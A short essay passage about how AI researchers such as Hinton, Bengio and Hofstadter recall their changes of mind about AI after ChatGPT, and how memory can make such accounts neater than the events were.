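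Memory causes a further problem, because people describe a change of mind after they know how it ended. Hinton's change was slow in one account and sudden in another. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* says that Bengio had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT, while he remembers first looking for its mistakes. The pressure for consistency that makes people's beliefs fit together could also make their memories neater, giving a change of mind a single cause and a clear sequence of steps.

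Hofstadter is the only one of the three whose earlier view someone else is known to have recorded in detail before 2023. Without Mitchell's book, a podcast listener could easily have concluded that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had suddenly frightened a lifelong sceptic.
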